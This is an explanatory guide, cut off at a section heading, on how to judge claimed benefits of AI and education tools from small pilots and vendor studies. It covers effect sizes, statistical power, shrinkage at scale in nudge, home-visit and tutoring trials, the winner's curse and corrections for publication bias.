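# How to judge claims of AI benefit from small pilot studies and vendor evaluations

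## What does it mean to say that an AI tool works?

Schools, employers, hospitals and governments are buying artificial intelligence (AI) tools based on claimed benefits such as higher test scores, faster work and fewer missed diagnoses. Many of these claims rest on a pilot, a small or short first trial of a tool, usually at chosen sites and with close support. Others rest on a vendor evaluation, a study that the tool's maker or seller ran, commissioned or paid for. Education researchers, economists and medical statisticians have long studied how far to trust such results, mostly for products that did not involve AI. They have repeatedly found that gains shrink when a product moves from a trial to ordinary users.

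The claim "students using our tutor gained 30 percent more" is invented but typical. It omits who the students were and how they came to use the tutor. It also omits the comparison, which could be classmates without the tutor, the same students a year earlier, or a forecast. The outcome could be a national exam or a quiz inside the product, taken the same afternoon or a year later. The claim also leaves out who did the measuring and the dosage, meaning how much people actually use the tool, for example in minutes a week.

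Real claims are similar to the invented one. In *Elevating Math Scores* (2023), the American non-profit Khan Academy reported that students who used MAP Accelerator, its online maths practice platform, for at least 30 minutes a week "exceeded growth projections by 26% to 38%". Most of the missing items appear later in the report. The comparison is with growth projected from national test data, the period is one school year, and only 18,009 of the 329,957 students, about one in eighteen, reached 30 minutes a week. Khan Academy also concedes that more motivated students may both practise more and learn more.

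### Compared with what?

A tool works if people do better with it than they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the same student with and without the tool at the same time, so researchers need to compare students who use it with a second group who don't. If the groups form by choice, they differ from the start. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, gives the example of schools that volunteer for a programme. These schools may have better teachers or more engaged parents, and so would have improved faster even without the programme.

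A randomised trial removes the choice by assigning people or sites by lottery to get the tool or not, so the groups differ only by chance. Those chance differences can still be large when numbers are small. If ten of twenty students are keen, a lottery that splits the twenty in half will put seven or more of the keen ones in the same group nearly one time in five. With two thousand students, a split that lopsided practically never happens.

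Whether a tool appears to work can depend as much on the comparison condition, meaning what the second group receives instead, as on the tool itself. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and the company Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When a student got a maths question wrong, the platform offered a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them. Students then answered the first question of the next topic correctly 56.2 percent of the time after hints, 60.7 percent after human tutoring and 66.2 percent after supervised AI tutoring. The result for supervised AI tutoring was therefore 10 percentage points higher than for hints, but 5.5 points higher than for human tutoring. The trial had no group that received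 no help.

### Percent, points and standard deviations

A marketing department can describe the increase from 60.7 to 66.2 percent as a gain of 5.5 percentage points, a 9 percent rise (5.5 is 9 percent of 60.7), or a 14 percent cut in wrong answers.

"30 percent more growth" is harder to interpret, because its size depends on the baseline growth. NWEA's *2025 Norms quick reference* (2025) gives typical scores on MAP Growth, the American school test used for the Khan Academy figures. The table adds 30 percent to a normal year's growth under those norms.

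| Grade and subject | Normal growth, fall to spring | 30 percent extra | Standard deviation of spring scores | Extra growth in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 maths | 15 points | 4.5 points | 16 | 0.28 |
| Grade 5 maths | 10 points | 3 points | 18 | 0.17 |
| Grade 8 maths | 7 points | 2.1 points | 20 | 0.11 |
| Grade 10 reading | 1 point | 0.3 points | 18 | 0.02 |

The last column is the effect size, which is the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. On most tests, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare results from different tests, but the effect size depends on which SD they use. Growth over a year varies less between students than scores do, so the same 3 points in grade 5 equal 0.17 SD of scores but 0.38 SD of growth.

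Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report one result in several units. They had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. A lottery decided who could use AI. On an unaided five-question test immediately afterwards, the students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3 percent. That is 13 percent more, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD), or about a third of one question. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. It had shrunk by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SD, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

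### How much of a result is luck?

Suppose a lottery gives 50 of 100 students a tutor. Those 50 average 65 on a test, the other 50 average 62, and the standard deviation (SD) of the scores is 15 points. The effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20 SD. A second lottery among the same students would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error is how far an estimate would typically vary by chance if the study were repeated. For a difference between two groups, it is the SD multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here that gives 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3 points. Researchers need four times as many students to halve the standard error.

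The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from roughly −3 to +9 points. A method that produces such intervals captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with both a useful tool and one that has no effect. In the LearnLM trial, AI-drafted tutoring had a 5.5-point advantage over human tutors, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4 (a Bayesian version, which readers can treat much the same way). This interval includes zero, though the LearnLM Team put the chance that the AI-drafted tutoring was better at 93.6 percent. The summary at the start of the paper gives the 5.5 points without the interval.

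Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. With 50 students in each group and a true effect of 0.20 SD, power is about 17 percent, so about five in six such studies would fail to detect the tutor's effect. Reaching the usual target of 80 percent requires about 390 students per group. For an effect of 0.05 SD, it requires more than 6,000 per group, and even more if the lottery assigns whole classes, since classmates resemble one another.

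### Being offered a tool and using it

A study can randomly assign access to a tool, but the people given access still decide whether to use it. Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to ten students and withholds it from ten similar ones. In each group, four students tend to practise, and they would score 70 without the tutor and 75 with it. The other six would never log in, and would score 55 whether or not they were offered the tutor.

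| | Four who practise | Six who do not | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the tutor | 75 | 55 | 63 |
| Not offered it | 70 | 55 | 61 |

The effect of being offered the tool (the intention-to-treat effect) is 63 − 61 = 2 points, which is the average gain a school should expect if it buys licences for everyone. The effect among users is 5 points, which a researcher can calculate by dividing 2 by the share who used the tutor, 0.4. That calculation is sound only if the offer had no effect on the six who didn't use the tutor and nobody in the other group got access to it. Without the group that was not offered the tutor, a researcher could only compare users with non-users. That difference is 75 − 55 = 20 points, but 15 of those points were there before the tutor was introduced.

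Contractor and Reyes allowed some students to use AI, and about 70 percent of them did. The 0.28 SD estimate is therefore the effect of access, and dividing it by 0.7 suggests an effect of about 0.40 SD among users. They also found that gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for students who had it write the essay. But students chose how to use it, so this difference partly reflects differences between the students themselves.

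Makers of educational software often report comparisons between students who use their product more and students who use it less. In *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, Khan Academy researchers compared students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week with similar students who practised for less than 15, and found that the first group's growth scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher. Laurence Holt pointed out in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) that only 4.7 percent of students in the study had practised for at least 30 minutes a week.

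Khan Academy has since run a better study. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, its head of efficacy research, Yamkovenko, explains that stronger students use such tools more, and that a teacher who adds a tool may improve other things at the same time. He and academic partners therefore measured how scores changed when average practice time changed within the same teacher's classes or the same school. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) reports the results for more than 200,000 students. The gain was 0.031 SD at the 11 or so minutes a week that a typical class practised, and the projected gain at 30 minutes is 0.085 SD. Part of the drop from 0.26 may come from a difference in units. If the older figure is in SDs of growth, it equals roughly 0.12 SD of scores in grade 5. The newer study did not use a lottery either, and its result depends on nothing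 else having improved in the years when practice went up. As a check on this, the researchers looked at reading scores, which did not rise along with maths practice.

The best way to measure the effect of more practice is to run an experiment that increases it. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which supervised sessions in school raised use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Students' motivation cannot explain that gain, so it would be wrong to dismiss every large gain reported for heavy users. However, the students got supervision along with the software, so a school that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

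Sellers have an obvious reason to prefer the effect among users. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan discusses an independent trial of his organisation's AI tutor. He chose to "anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The gain without that adjustment was about half as large.

### Can it work, and does it work?

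An efficacy trial tests whether a tool can work under good conditions, and an effectiveness trial tests whether it does work in ordinary ones. The distinction comes from medicine and public health, where Brian Flay set out the definitions in 1986. In the Education Endowment Foundation's efficacy trials, the developer of a programme stays closely involved. Its effectiveness trials usually include a hundred or more schools, which is too many for the developer to stay as involved.

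The LearnLM trial tested efficacy under close human supervision. Seventeen expert tutors read every message before a student saw it, and they edited or rewrote about a quarter. Most often they changed the pace, because the model kept asking probing questions after the student had lost patience. The trial did not test the unsupervised version a school might buy.

A tool that fails under good conditions is unlikely to succeed under worse ones, but success under good conditions doesn't show that it will work under ordinary ones. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* notes that a null result in ordinary conditions is ambiguous if nobody ran an efficacy trial first. The tool may be ineffective, or it may work but have been delivered poorly.

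Pilots come before both. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF's programme pipeline of evidence generation* puts a pilot at 10 to 20 schools or other settings and a full trial at 50 to 100, so the LearnLM trial's five schools would be few even for a pilot. According to *Pilot Studies*, from the US federal health research centre NCCIH, a pilot answers "Can I do this?" and not "Does this intervention work?" It can show whether people sign up and stay, and whether staff can deliver the intervention as designed. The centre advises setting a pass mark in advance, for instance that 70 percent of participants attend at least 8 of 12 sessions. A pilot can also record how much the tool costs and how many staff hours it takes.

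A small pilot can reliably detect only common harms. If a tool seriously harms one user in a hundred, about three in four pilots with 30 users will include no cases.

NCCIH calls any effect size from a pilot uninterpretable. That is a little too strict for a buyer, who can still learn something from the confidence interval. With 15 students in each group, an estimate of 0.40 SD has an interval from about −0.3 to +1.1. Large harm is therefore unlikely, but anything from a smaller harm to a very large benefit remains possible. The 0.40 itself is a poor forecast, especially if the pilot drew attention because the number was high (the winner's curse).

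### How big is a big effect?

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. A gain of 0.20 SD moves the same student to the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.40 SD to the 66th.

For decades researchers followed the psychologist Jacob Cohen in calling effects of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen drew on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, largely with undergraduates. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) replaced these benchmarks with ones based on 747 randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests. Effects below 0.05 SD are small, those from 0.05 to just under 0.20 are medium, and those of 0.20 or more are large. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD. Kraft would call even 0.10 or 0.15 SD large if it came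 from a big trial with a broad test and an analysis plan published in advance. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36 percent of effects were below 0.05 SD and added that including unpublished failures would raise that share.

On this scale, the invented tutor's 30 percent, which is 0.17 SD for a fifth grader, would be a medium effect if it came from a lottery and counted everyone offered the tutor. The scale does not apply to the 0.28 SD that Contractor and Reyes found, because they used five questions on a topic students had just studied, and scores on such a test are much easier to raise than scores on a broad school test. Tests that developers write themselves have the same problem.

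Sellers often convert effect sizes into months of learning, but months are a less concrete measure because older students gain so little in a year that the same effect converts to many more months. By Kraft's figures, a gain of 0.20 SD in maths equals under two months' progress for a second grader and over seven months' for a ninth grader.

Judgements of benefit should also consider cost. Kraft compares intensive tutoring in Chicago with free school breakfasts for everyone. The tutoring raised maths scores by 0.23 SD among those who received it and cost more than $2,500 per student each year, while the breakfasts raised scores by 0.09 SD and cost $50 to $200. He rates the breakfasts at least as impressive, partly because schools anywhere can serve them without having to recruit and train good tutors.

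## How much do gains shrink between a pilot and wide use?

To measure shrinkage properly, researchers would need to test a tool in a pilot, expand it unchanged, and test it again on the same outcome. The best available studies instead compare published trials with larger government ones, follow a programme from one country to another, or group trials by size. They mostly find smaller effects in wider use, but part of each gap has causes other than the expansion itself.

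### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that removes no options and barely alters the money at stake. Two American "nudge units" design and test these changes, the Office of Evaluation Sciences for federal agencies and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team mainly for cities. Both gave two economists the results of every trial they ran between 2015 and mid-2019, most of which had never appeared in a journal or working paper.

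DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared 126 randomised government trials of nudges, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials published in academic journals. They looked at take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as re-enrolling in a savings plan. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points, about one sixth as much, in the government trials.

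An estimated 70 percent of the gap between the effects in the journal trials and those in the government units' trials comes from selective publication, meaning that positive or statistically significant results are published more often than others. The journal trials' small size made this worse, because a small trial reaches significance only when its estimate is large. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The journal trials more often involved face-to-face contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

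A complete record of the academic trials would probably have shown an average effect of about 3.6 points, so selective publication, rather than the move into government, accounts for roughly 5 points of the 7.3-point gap. This split is uncertain, though. An earlier version, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), put the corrected journal average at 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.9, and concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap.

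Comparing the published and government trials shows how wrong a reader would be to use the published average as a forecast for a typical government trial. Many people make roughly that mistake. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the government average, the median forecast was 4 points, though people who worked on nudges for a living were much closer, with a median of 1.95. Comparing the trials cannot show how much a particular nudge's effect shrinks when it expands, because the government trials were not scaled-up versions of the published ones.

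An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having, since rewording a letter costs almost nothing. The figure also averages over every version the units tried, and an agency can keep only the best one.

### One programme in three countries

In 1986 researchers in Kingston, Jamaica, began a trial in which community health workers visited malnourished children aged 9 to 24 months every week for two years. The workers brought toys and picture books, and showed mothers how to play with their children in ways that build language and thinking. About twenty years after the visits ended, the children who had been visited were earning 25 percent more than the comparison group.

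Colombia and then Peru adapted the model, and *70 to 700 to 70,000* (Araujo, Rubio-Codina and Schady, 2021) compares the three versions. The table combines figures from the trials with figures from *Threats and opportunities in taking promising results to scale*, by the economist David McKenzie for the World Bank.

| | Jamaica | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children visited | 64 | about 720 | over 67,000 |
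| What the lottery assigned | 129 children | 96 towns | 180 districts |
| Time from start to measurement | 2 years | 18 months | about 2 years |
| Effect on child development | 0.88 SD | 0.18 to 0.26 SD | 0.10 SD |

In Colombia the visitors were local mothers whom families in a national welfare programme had elected to represent them. The researchers chose them so that the government could later run the same model nationwide. When the visits ended, children in the visited towns scored 0.26 SD higher on cognition and 0.22 SD higher on language comprehension. Andrew, Attanasio and colleagues (2018) tested the children again two years later and found no effect (*Impacts 2 years after a scalable early childhood development intervention*). Their estimate for cognitive skills was −0.03 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.17, which is consistent with a small lasting benefit but not one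 as large as Jamaica's.

Peru's government created its home-visiting programme, Cuna Más, in 2012 and reached more than 67,000 children within three years. A lottery decided which districts got visits first and which got them last. Araujo, Dormal and colleagues (2021), in *Visitas domiciliarias a escala y desarrollo infantil*, used this order to compare 4,685 children. Being offered visits raised development scores by 0.10 SD. About a third of the families in the early districts never received a visit, and the effect among families who did was 0.15 SD.

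Luck in a small sample may not explain much of the Jamaican result, because three other Jamaican trials of similar size found effects of 1.1, 0.94 and 0.28 SD (only the last was not statistically significant). Differences in measurement may explain more, since the Jamaican test may have been more sensitive to what the visitors taught. The Jamaican trial's reports also don't make clear whether researchers replaced families who didn't want visits. If they did, the 0.88 SD is closer to an effect among families who accepted visits, and it should be compared with Peru's 0.15 SD rather than 0.10.

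Growth alone poorly explains the first and largest drop. McKenzie notes that trials in Bangladesh and India also found much smaller effects, although the children there were at least as disadvantaged as the Jamaican ones. Dadisman, Nickow and Oreopoulos (2024) report in *The Impact of Early Childhood Parenting Interventions on Child Learning* that virtually no adaptation in another country came near 0.88 SD. Much of the gain seems to have disappeared when the programme moved beyond Jamaica and its original team, before it became large.

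The second drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that families in Peru missed more visits than families in Colombia. By McKenzie's figures, Colombian families received 79 percent of the planned visits and Peruvian families 32 percent, including families who received none. If gains rise in proportion to visits, a full schedule would have produced gains of 0.23 to 0.33 SD in Colombia and 0.31 SD in Peru. The calculation is rough because the trials used different tests, but missed visits could account for the entire difference between the two countries.

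A smaller effect can add up to a larger total benefit if it reaches many more children. Peru's programme reached about a thousand times as many children as Jamaica's with about a ninth of the effect, so the total gain was over a hundred times as large. Araujo and colleagues estimate that the benefits were 5.4 times the costs.

### Tutoring programmes of different sizes

Tutoring has been tested in many more trials. After the COVID-19 school closures, American districts spent billions of dollars on it, partly because earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) had found average gains of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials of one-to-one or small-group tutoring by people. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but effects were steadily smaller in programmes with more students.

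| Students assigned to tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

Most of the trials (59 percent) were of programmes with fewer than 100 students. But the researchers estimate that about three quarters of American public school students attend districts where a tutoring programme would serve 1,000 or more.

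For a large American district that cares about standardised tests, Kraft and colleagues prefer estimates from American tutoring trials that used such tests. The estimated effects are 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones, at most half the overall average. The 0.16 estimate is imprecise because only nine of the 265 trials had at least 1,000 tutored students.

These are different programmes of different sizes, not the same programmes before and after they grew. Larger ones tended to run for fewer weeks and offer less one-to-one tutoring. Such differences, along with those in subject, test and date, account for roughly 30 percent of the relationship between size and effect. The evidence on selective publication is mixed. Statistical checks found little sign of missing or manipulated results, but trials in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.45 SD, compared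 with 0.22 SD in other reports.

Some of the decline may come from expressing gains in standard deviations (SD). A small programme can pick students who all score at about the same level, so their scores have a small SD. A gain of 3 points is 0.30 SD in a group whose scores have an SD of 10, but 0.20 SD in a group with an SD of 15, even though the students in both groups have learned the same amount.

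Studies of very large programmes have found even smaller gains, though most did not assign tutoring by lottery. Kraft and colleagues describe eight American districts that gave more than 12,000 students tutoring or small-group teaching in 2022–23. The estimated gains were 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. In Nashville, which hired its own teachers as tutors and got students to attend, the gain was 0.09 SD in reading, with none in maths. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' maths scores by 0.06 SD and had no measurable effect on older pupils. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect of a statewide tutoring scheme.

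The Personalized Learning Initiative, which the University of Chicago Education Lab runs with the research organisation MDRC, uses a lottery. Its early results covered about 2,000 students, and the university's own news service, UChicago News, described the effects on maths as large. In the 2023–24 school year, the study covered more than 17,000 students and found effects of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, according to THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025). The later figures include virtual and computer-assisted tutoring, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The University of Chicago Education Lab's *PLI Interim Report* (2025) also reports that students were getting far less tutoring than they needed for the full benefit.

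### Large trials in general

Small effects are also normal in large trials of other school programmes. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) collected 141 trials commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and a US federal education research centre. The trials covered 1.2 million students, and the average effect was 0.06 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis did not compare each programme with its own pilot, so this average does not show how much effects shrank after the pilot. The confidence intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average. At that width, a trial with the average effect would have an interval from about −0.09 to +0.21 SD, which ranges from modest harm to a large benefit on Kraft's scale.

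The size of the gains also depends on who runs the programme. Eva Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, gathered hundreds of results on programmes in developing countries, such as cash transfers and deworming. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for study size. A Kenyan experiment with contract teachers, covered later, found the same contrast within a single programme. Vivalt also found that the effects of the same type of programme varied widely between studies, so one evaluation is a weak guide to the results of another.

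### Where "50 to 90 percent" comes from

People who write about scaling often quote a much more dramatic number. In *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (2026), the economist John List writes that "between 50 to 90 percent of results will lose voltage at scale", across fields from software development to medicine and education. "Losing voltage" is his phrase for an effect that weakens as a programme grows. He gives no data for the figure at that point and credits it to his own work from 2022, the year his book for general readers, *The Voltage Effect*, came out.

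The sentence gives the share of results that weaken, but readers may take it to mean that a typical programme loses 50 to 90 percent of its effect. A programme whose effect fell from 0.20 to 0.19 SD would count the same as one whose effect fell to zero.

The lower end of List's range, 50 percent, may also reflect only chance. If a programme's true effect stays the same and researchers estimate it twice with equally good studies, the second estimate will be lower about half the time. So if List's range comes from comparing estimates, we would see 50 percent even with no systematic loss. In *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect*, Al-Ubaydli, Lai and List say only that effects get smaller "in most cases", and the evidence on nudges, home visits and tutoring supports that milder claim much better than it supports a percentage.

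### When effects hold or grow

The government nudges and Peru's home visits both had effects clearly above zero. The sociologist Peter Rossi's "Iron Law" of evaluation, that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero, is therefore wrong if taken literally. The Center for Global Development's *Scaling Programs Effectively* likewise calls "Nothing scales!" an overstatement, since many programmes have worked at scale.

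Kraft and colleagues found that larger tutoring programmes kept more of the effect seen in small ones if they had a full set of recommended features: in-person tutoring at school during school hours, at most three students per tutor, at least three sessions a week, at least 15 hours in total, and a set curriculum. Among programmes with all these features, the average effect was 18 percent smaller in those with 100 to 399 students than in those with fewer than 100, compared with 42 percent smaller among all programmes. At 400 to 999 students, the average effect was 44 percent smaller among programmes with all the features and 54 percent smaller among all programmes.

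In recent American trials that used standardised tests, and with extreme results removed, gains from programmes with the full set of features did not decline with programme size up to 999 students. It is unknown whether this would hold in a big district, because only one programme with 1,000 or more students had all the features.

A second Colombian programme had an effect close to that of the first. Attanasio, Baker-Henningham and colleagues (2022), in *Early Stimulation and Nutrition*, tested better play and learning activities within an existing parenting service and found a gain of 0.16 SD, just below the range for the earlier home visits.

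*Literacy Tutoring in Oakland Unified School District*, by the American education research centre CRPE, reports another possible success, from an online tutoring programme across a whole Californian district. Students gained an extra 1.3 months of learning in phonics from about 18 hours of tutoring. This is about 0.05 SD, since CRPE counts one standard deviation as 27 months. The study did not use a lottery. The gain may well be real, but a district that expected the 0.42 SD of the pooled trials would get only about an eighth of it.

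Some products should work better with more users. McKenzie gives the example of a recruitment platform for migrants, which needs many employers and many workers before it can match them well, so a pilot would understate its value. He is reasoning from projects he has worked on and does not report a measured increase. He also notes that costs per person can fall as a program grows, because developers spread the cost of writing materials over more users. Software is an extreme case of this. An AI tutor could therefore lose half its effect between the pilot and wide use and still give better value for money than in the pilot.

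### What discount should a buyer apply?

The losses vary too much for a standard discount. The table shows how much of the higher figure remained in each comparison.

| Comparison | Higher figure | Lower figure | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges: journals and government units | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |
| Home visits: Jamaica and Colombia | 0.88 SD | 0.18 to 0.26 SD | 20 to 30% |
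| Home visits: Colombia and Peru | 0.18 to 0.26 SD | 0.10 SD | 38 to 56% |
| Tutoring: under 100 students and 1,000 or more | 0.55 SD | 0.14 SD | 25% |

If a pilot found a gain of 0.40 SD, these shares would imply a gain of 0.06 to 0.22 SD in wide use. Well-designed tutoring programmes of moderate size kept 82 percent, which would imply 0.33 SD. The right discount also depends on how the pilot's result reached the buyer. Selective publication accounts for most of the loss in the nudge comparison, so a result that the researchers had committed to publish whatever it showed should be discounted less than one that a seller picked from several.

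Even a good average is a poor guide to the effect of a single programme. Across all 265 tutoring trials, the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall, runs from −0.31 to +1.16 SD. A buyer can reasonably expect a smaller effect than the pilot found, though the tool may do nothing, or occasionally do better than it did in the pilot. The average of large trials of similar programmes is a safer starting point for a forecast than any fixed fraction of the pilot's result. For tutoring in a large American district, that starting point would be about 0.16 SD.

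## Why do small studies and reviews of them overstate effects?

Selective publication accounted for most of the gap in effect size between the journal trials of nudges and the government ones. When people mainly notice results that look impressive, the average of those results overstates the true effect, even if no one committed fraud or did careless work.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD, the median effect in Kraft's collection of school trials. A district tries it on 100 students, 50 with the tutor and 50 without, which gives a standard error of 0.20 SD. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the estimated benefit must exceed 0.39 SD to be significant. Any significant benefit the study finds will therefore be more than 3.9 times the true effect.

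Luck lifts an estimate that far about 7 percent of the time. Just under 1 percent of such studies will be significant in the wrong direction, as if the tutor did harm, which brings the power to about 8 percent. The average of the significant positive results follows from the shape of the bell curve:

average = true effect + standard error × (height of the curve at the cut-off ÷ share of the curve beyond it)

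The cut-off is 1.46 standard errors above the true effect. At that point the standard bell curve has a height of 0.137, and 7.2 percent of its area lies beyond. The average estimate above the cut-off is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.137 ÷ 0.072) = 0.48 SD, nearly five times the true effect. The table shows the same calculation for larger studies of the same tutor.

| Students per group | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant positive result |
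|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 SD | 0.39 SD | 8% | 0.48 SD |
| 200 | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD | 17% | 0.25 SD |
| 500 | 0.06 SD | 0.12 SD | 35% | 0.17 SD |
| 2,000 | 0.03 SD | 0.06 SD | 89% | 0.11 SD |

With 2,000 students per group, almost nine studies in ten reach significance, so ignoring the rest does hardly any damage.

Buyers can also learn very little about the size of an effect from a significant result in a small study, because the reported size depends mostly on the sample size. With 50 students per group, significant positive results average 0.47 SD if the tutor has no effect, 0.48 if the true effect is 0.10, and 0.50 if it is 0.20. Such results do become more common as the true effect grows (2.5, 7 and 17 percent of studies), so seeing one gives a buyer some evidence that the tutor works.

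Small size alone does not bias a study. If the district had promised to publish its result whatever it was, the estimate would be imprecise but as likely to be too low as too high. The winner's curse arises only when someone selects which results to report based on what they show, and journal editors are not the only people who can do this.

### Filters inside a study

Reporting only the best of several outcomes can overstate an effect, even if researchers hide no studies and run no significance tests. Suppose the district measures five outcomes, each with a true effect of 0.10 SD and a standard error of 0.20, and reports only the largest estimate in its press release. If the outcomes are unrelated, that estimate will average 0.33 SD. Outcomes for the same students are usually correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them the average is 0.26 SD, still more than double the true effect.

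Testing many subgroups makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who makes twenty unrelated comparisons of a useless tool has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant benefit. Significant results are also more exaggerated in subgroups, because each is smaller than the whole sample. With half the students, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.28 SD and the smallest significant estimate from 0.39 to 0.55 SD. A claim that a tool "worked especially well for struggling readers" deserves suspicion unless the researchers named that group in advance.

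Stopping a study early overstates effects in a similar way. If a company tests for significance after every ten students per group and stops as soon as a result is significant, the chance of a false positive over five checks is about 14 percent, instead of the nominal 5 percent. The estimated effects are distorted even more, because a study can stop at the first check only if the measured effect is at least 0.88 SD.

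Published results also overstate effects when less successful pilots go unreported. A company that runs ten pilots of the 0.10 SD tutor, each with 50 students per group, has a 53 percent chance of at least one significant success. It may have sensible reasons for dropping the others, such as a school that changed its timetable halfway through, but a buyer who reads the one case study cannot tell that there were nine more pilots.

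### Averaging does not remove the bias

Chance errors cancel out when researchers average many studies in a meta-analysis, but only if the average includes studies that underestimate the effect as well as those that overestimate it.

If a reviewer pools 40 published pilots of the tutor, all of them significant successes, the estimate will be about 0.48 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.54, far above the true effect of 0.10 SD. It would take about 555 pilots to produce that many significant successes. Adding another 40 such pilots would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate. Less selective publication inflates the estimate less, but if every significant success is published and only one in five of the other pilots is, the published average is still 0.19 SD, almost twice the true effect.

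Reviewers give precise studies more weight, which should help large trials correct an inflated average. But this advantage shrinks as the estimated variation in true effects between studies grows, so small studies have the most influence where results are most scattered. The usual formula gives each study a weight of 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²), where SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If τ is zero, a trial with 2,000 students per group counts 40 times as much as a pilot with 50 per group. If τ is 0.75, the estimate for one well-known set of ChatGPT studies, the large trial counts only 7 percent more.

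### How statisticians look for missing results

The oldest check for missing studies is the funnel plot, a chart with one dot per study. Each dot's horizontal position shows the estimated effect, and its vertical position shows the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. If no studies are missing, the dots form a symmetrical upside-down funnel, because small studies scatter widely to both sides. If disappointing small studies are missing, the bottom corner on the disappointing side is empty. Egger's test measures how lopsided the funnel is. Trim-and-fill adds mirror images of the unmatched dots and recalculates the average effect.

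A related correction, PET-PEESE, fits a line through the dots and extends it to a standard error of zero, as if for an infinitely large study. A straight line through the first and last rows of the table above ends at 0.04 SD, which is too low, while a curve based on the square of the standard error ends at the correct value, 0.10. An analyst with real data doesn't know the correct value and has to pick a rule for choosing between the straight line and the curve.

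A weakness of all these methods is that small studies can show larger effects because the effects really are larger. Small tutoring programmes, for instance, are often more intensive than big ones, so their funnel plot would be lopsided even if every trial had been published.

Selection models look for sudden drops in the number of published results, such as just below the threshold for significance. Suppose a review contains 50 results that barely reach significance and 10 that barely miss it. Chance alone would put roughly as many just below the threshold as just above it, so the model infers that near misses were published about a fifth as often, and in effect counts each one five times. It makes the same kind of comparison between positive and negative results. *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) proposes drawing a histogram of every study's estimate divided by its standard error,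 so that readers can see any sudden drop at 1.96 (the significance threshold) or at zero. Real differences between large and small studies are unlikely to cause such a drop.

Regression adjustments and selection models can give very different estimates from the same studies. In *Statistical methodology for social science meta-analysis*, an address to a society of meta-analysis specialists, Pustejovsky (2026) analysed one set of studies three ways. The plain average was 0.30. A PET-PEESE regression adjustment gave 0.25, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.75. A selection model gave 0.05, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.23, and estimated that 322 studies were missing, though the number could be anywhere from 61 to 1,258.

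### Averaging over the corrections

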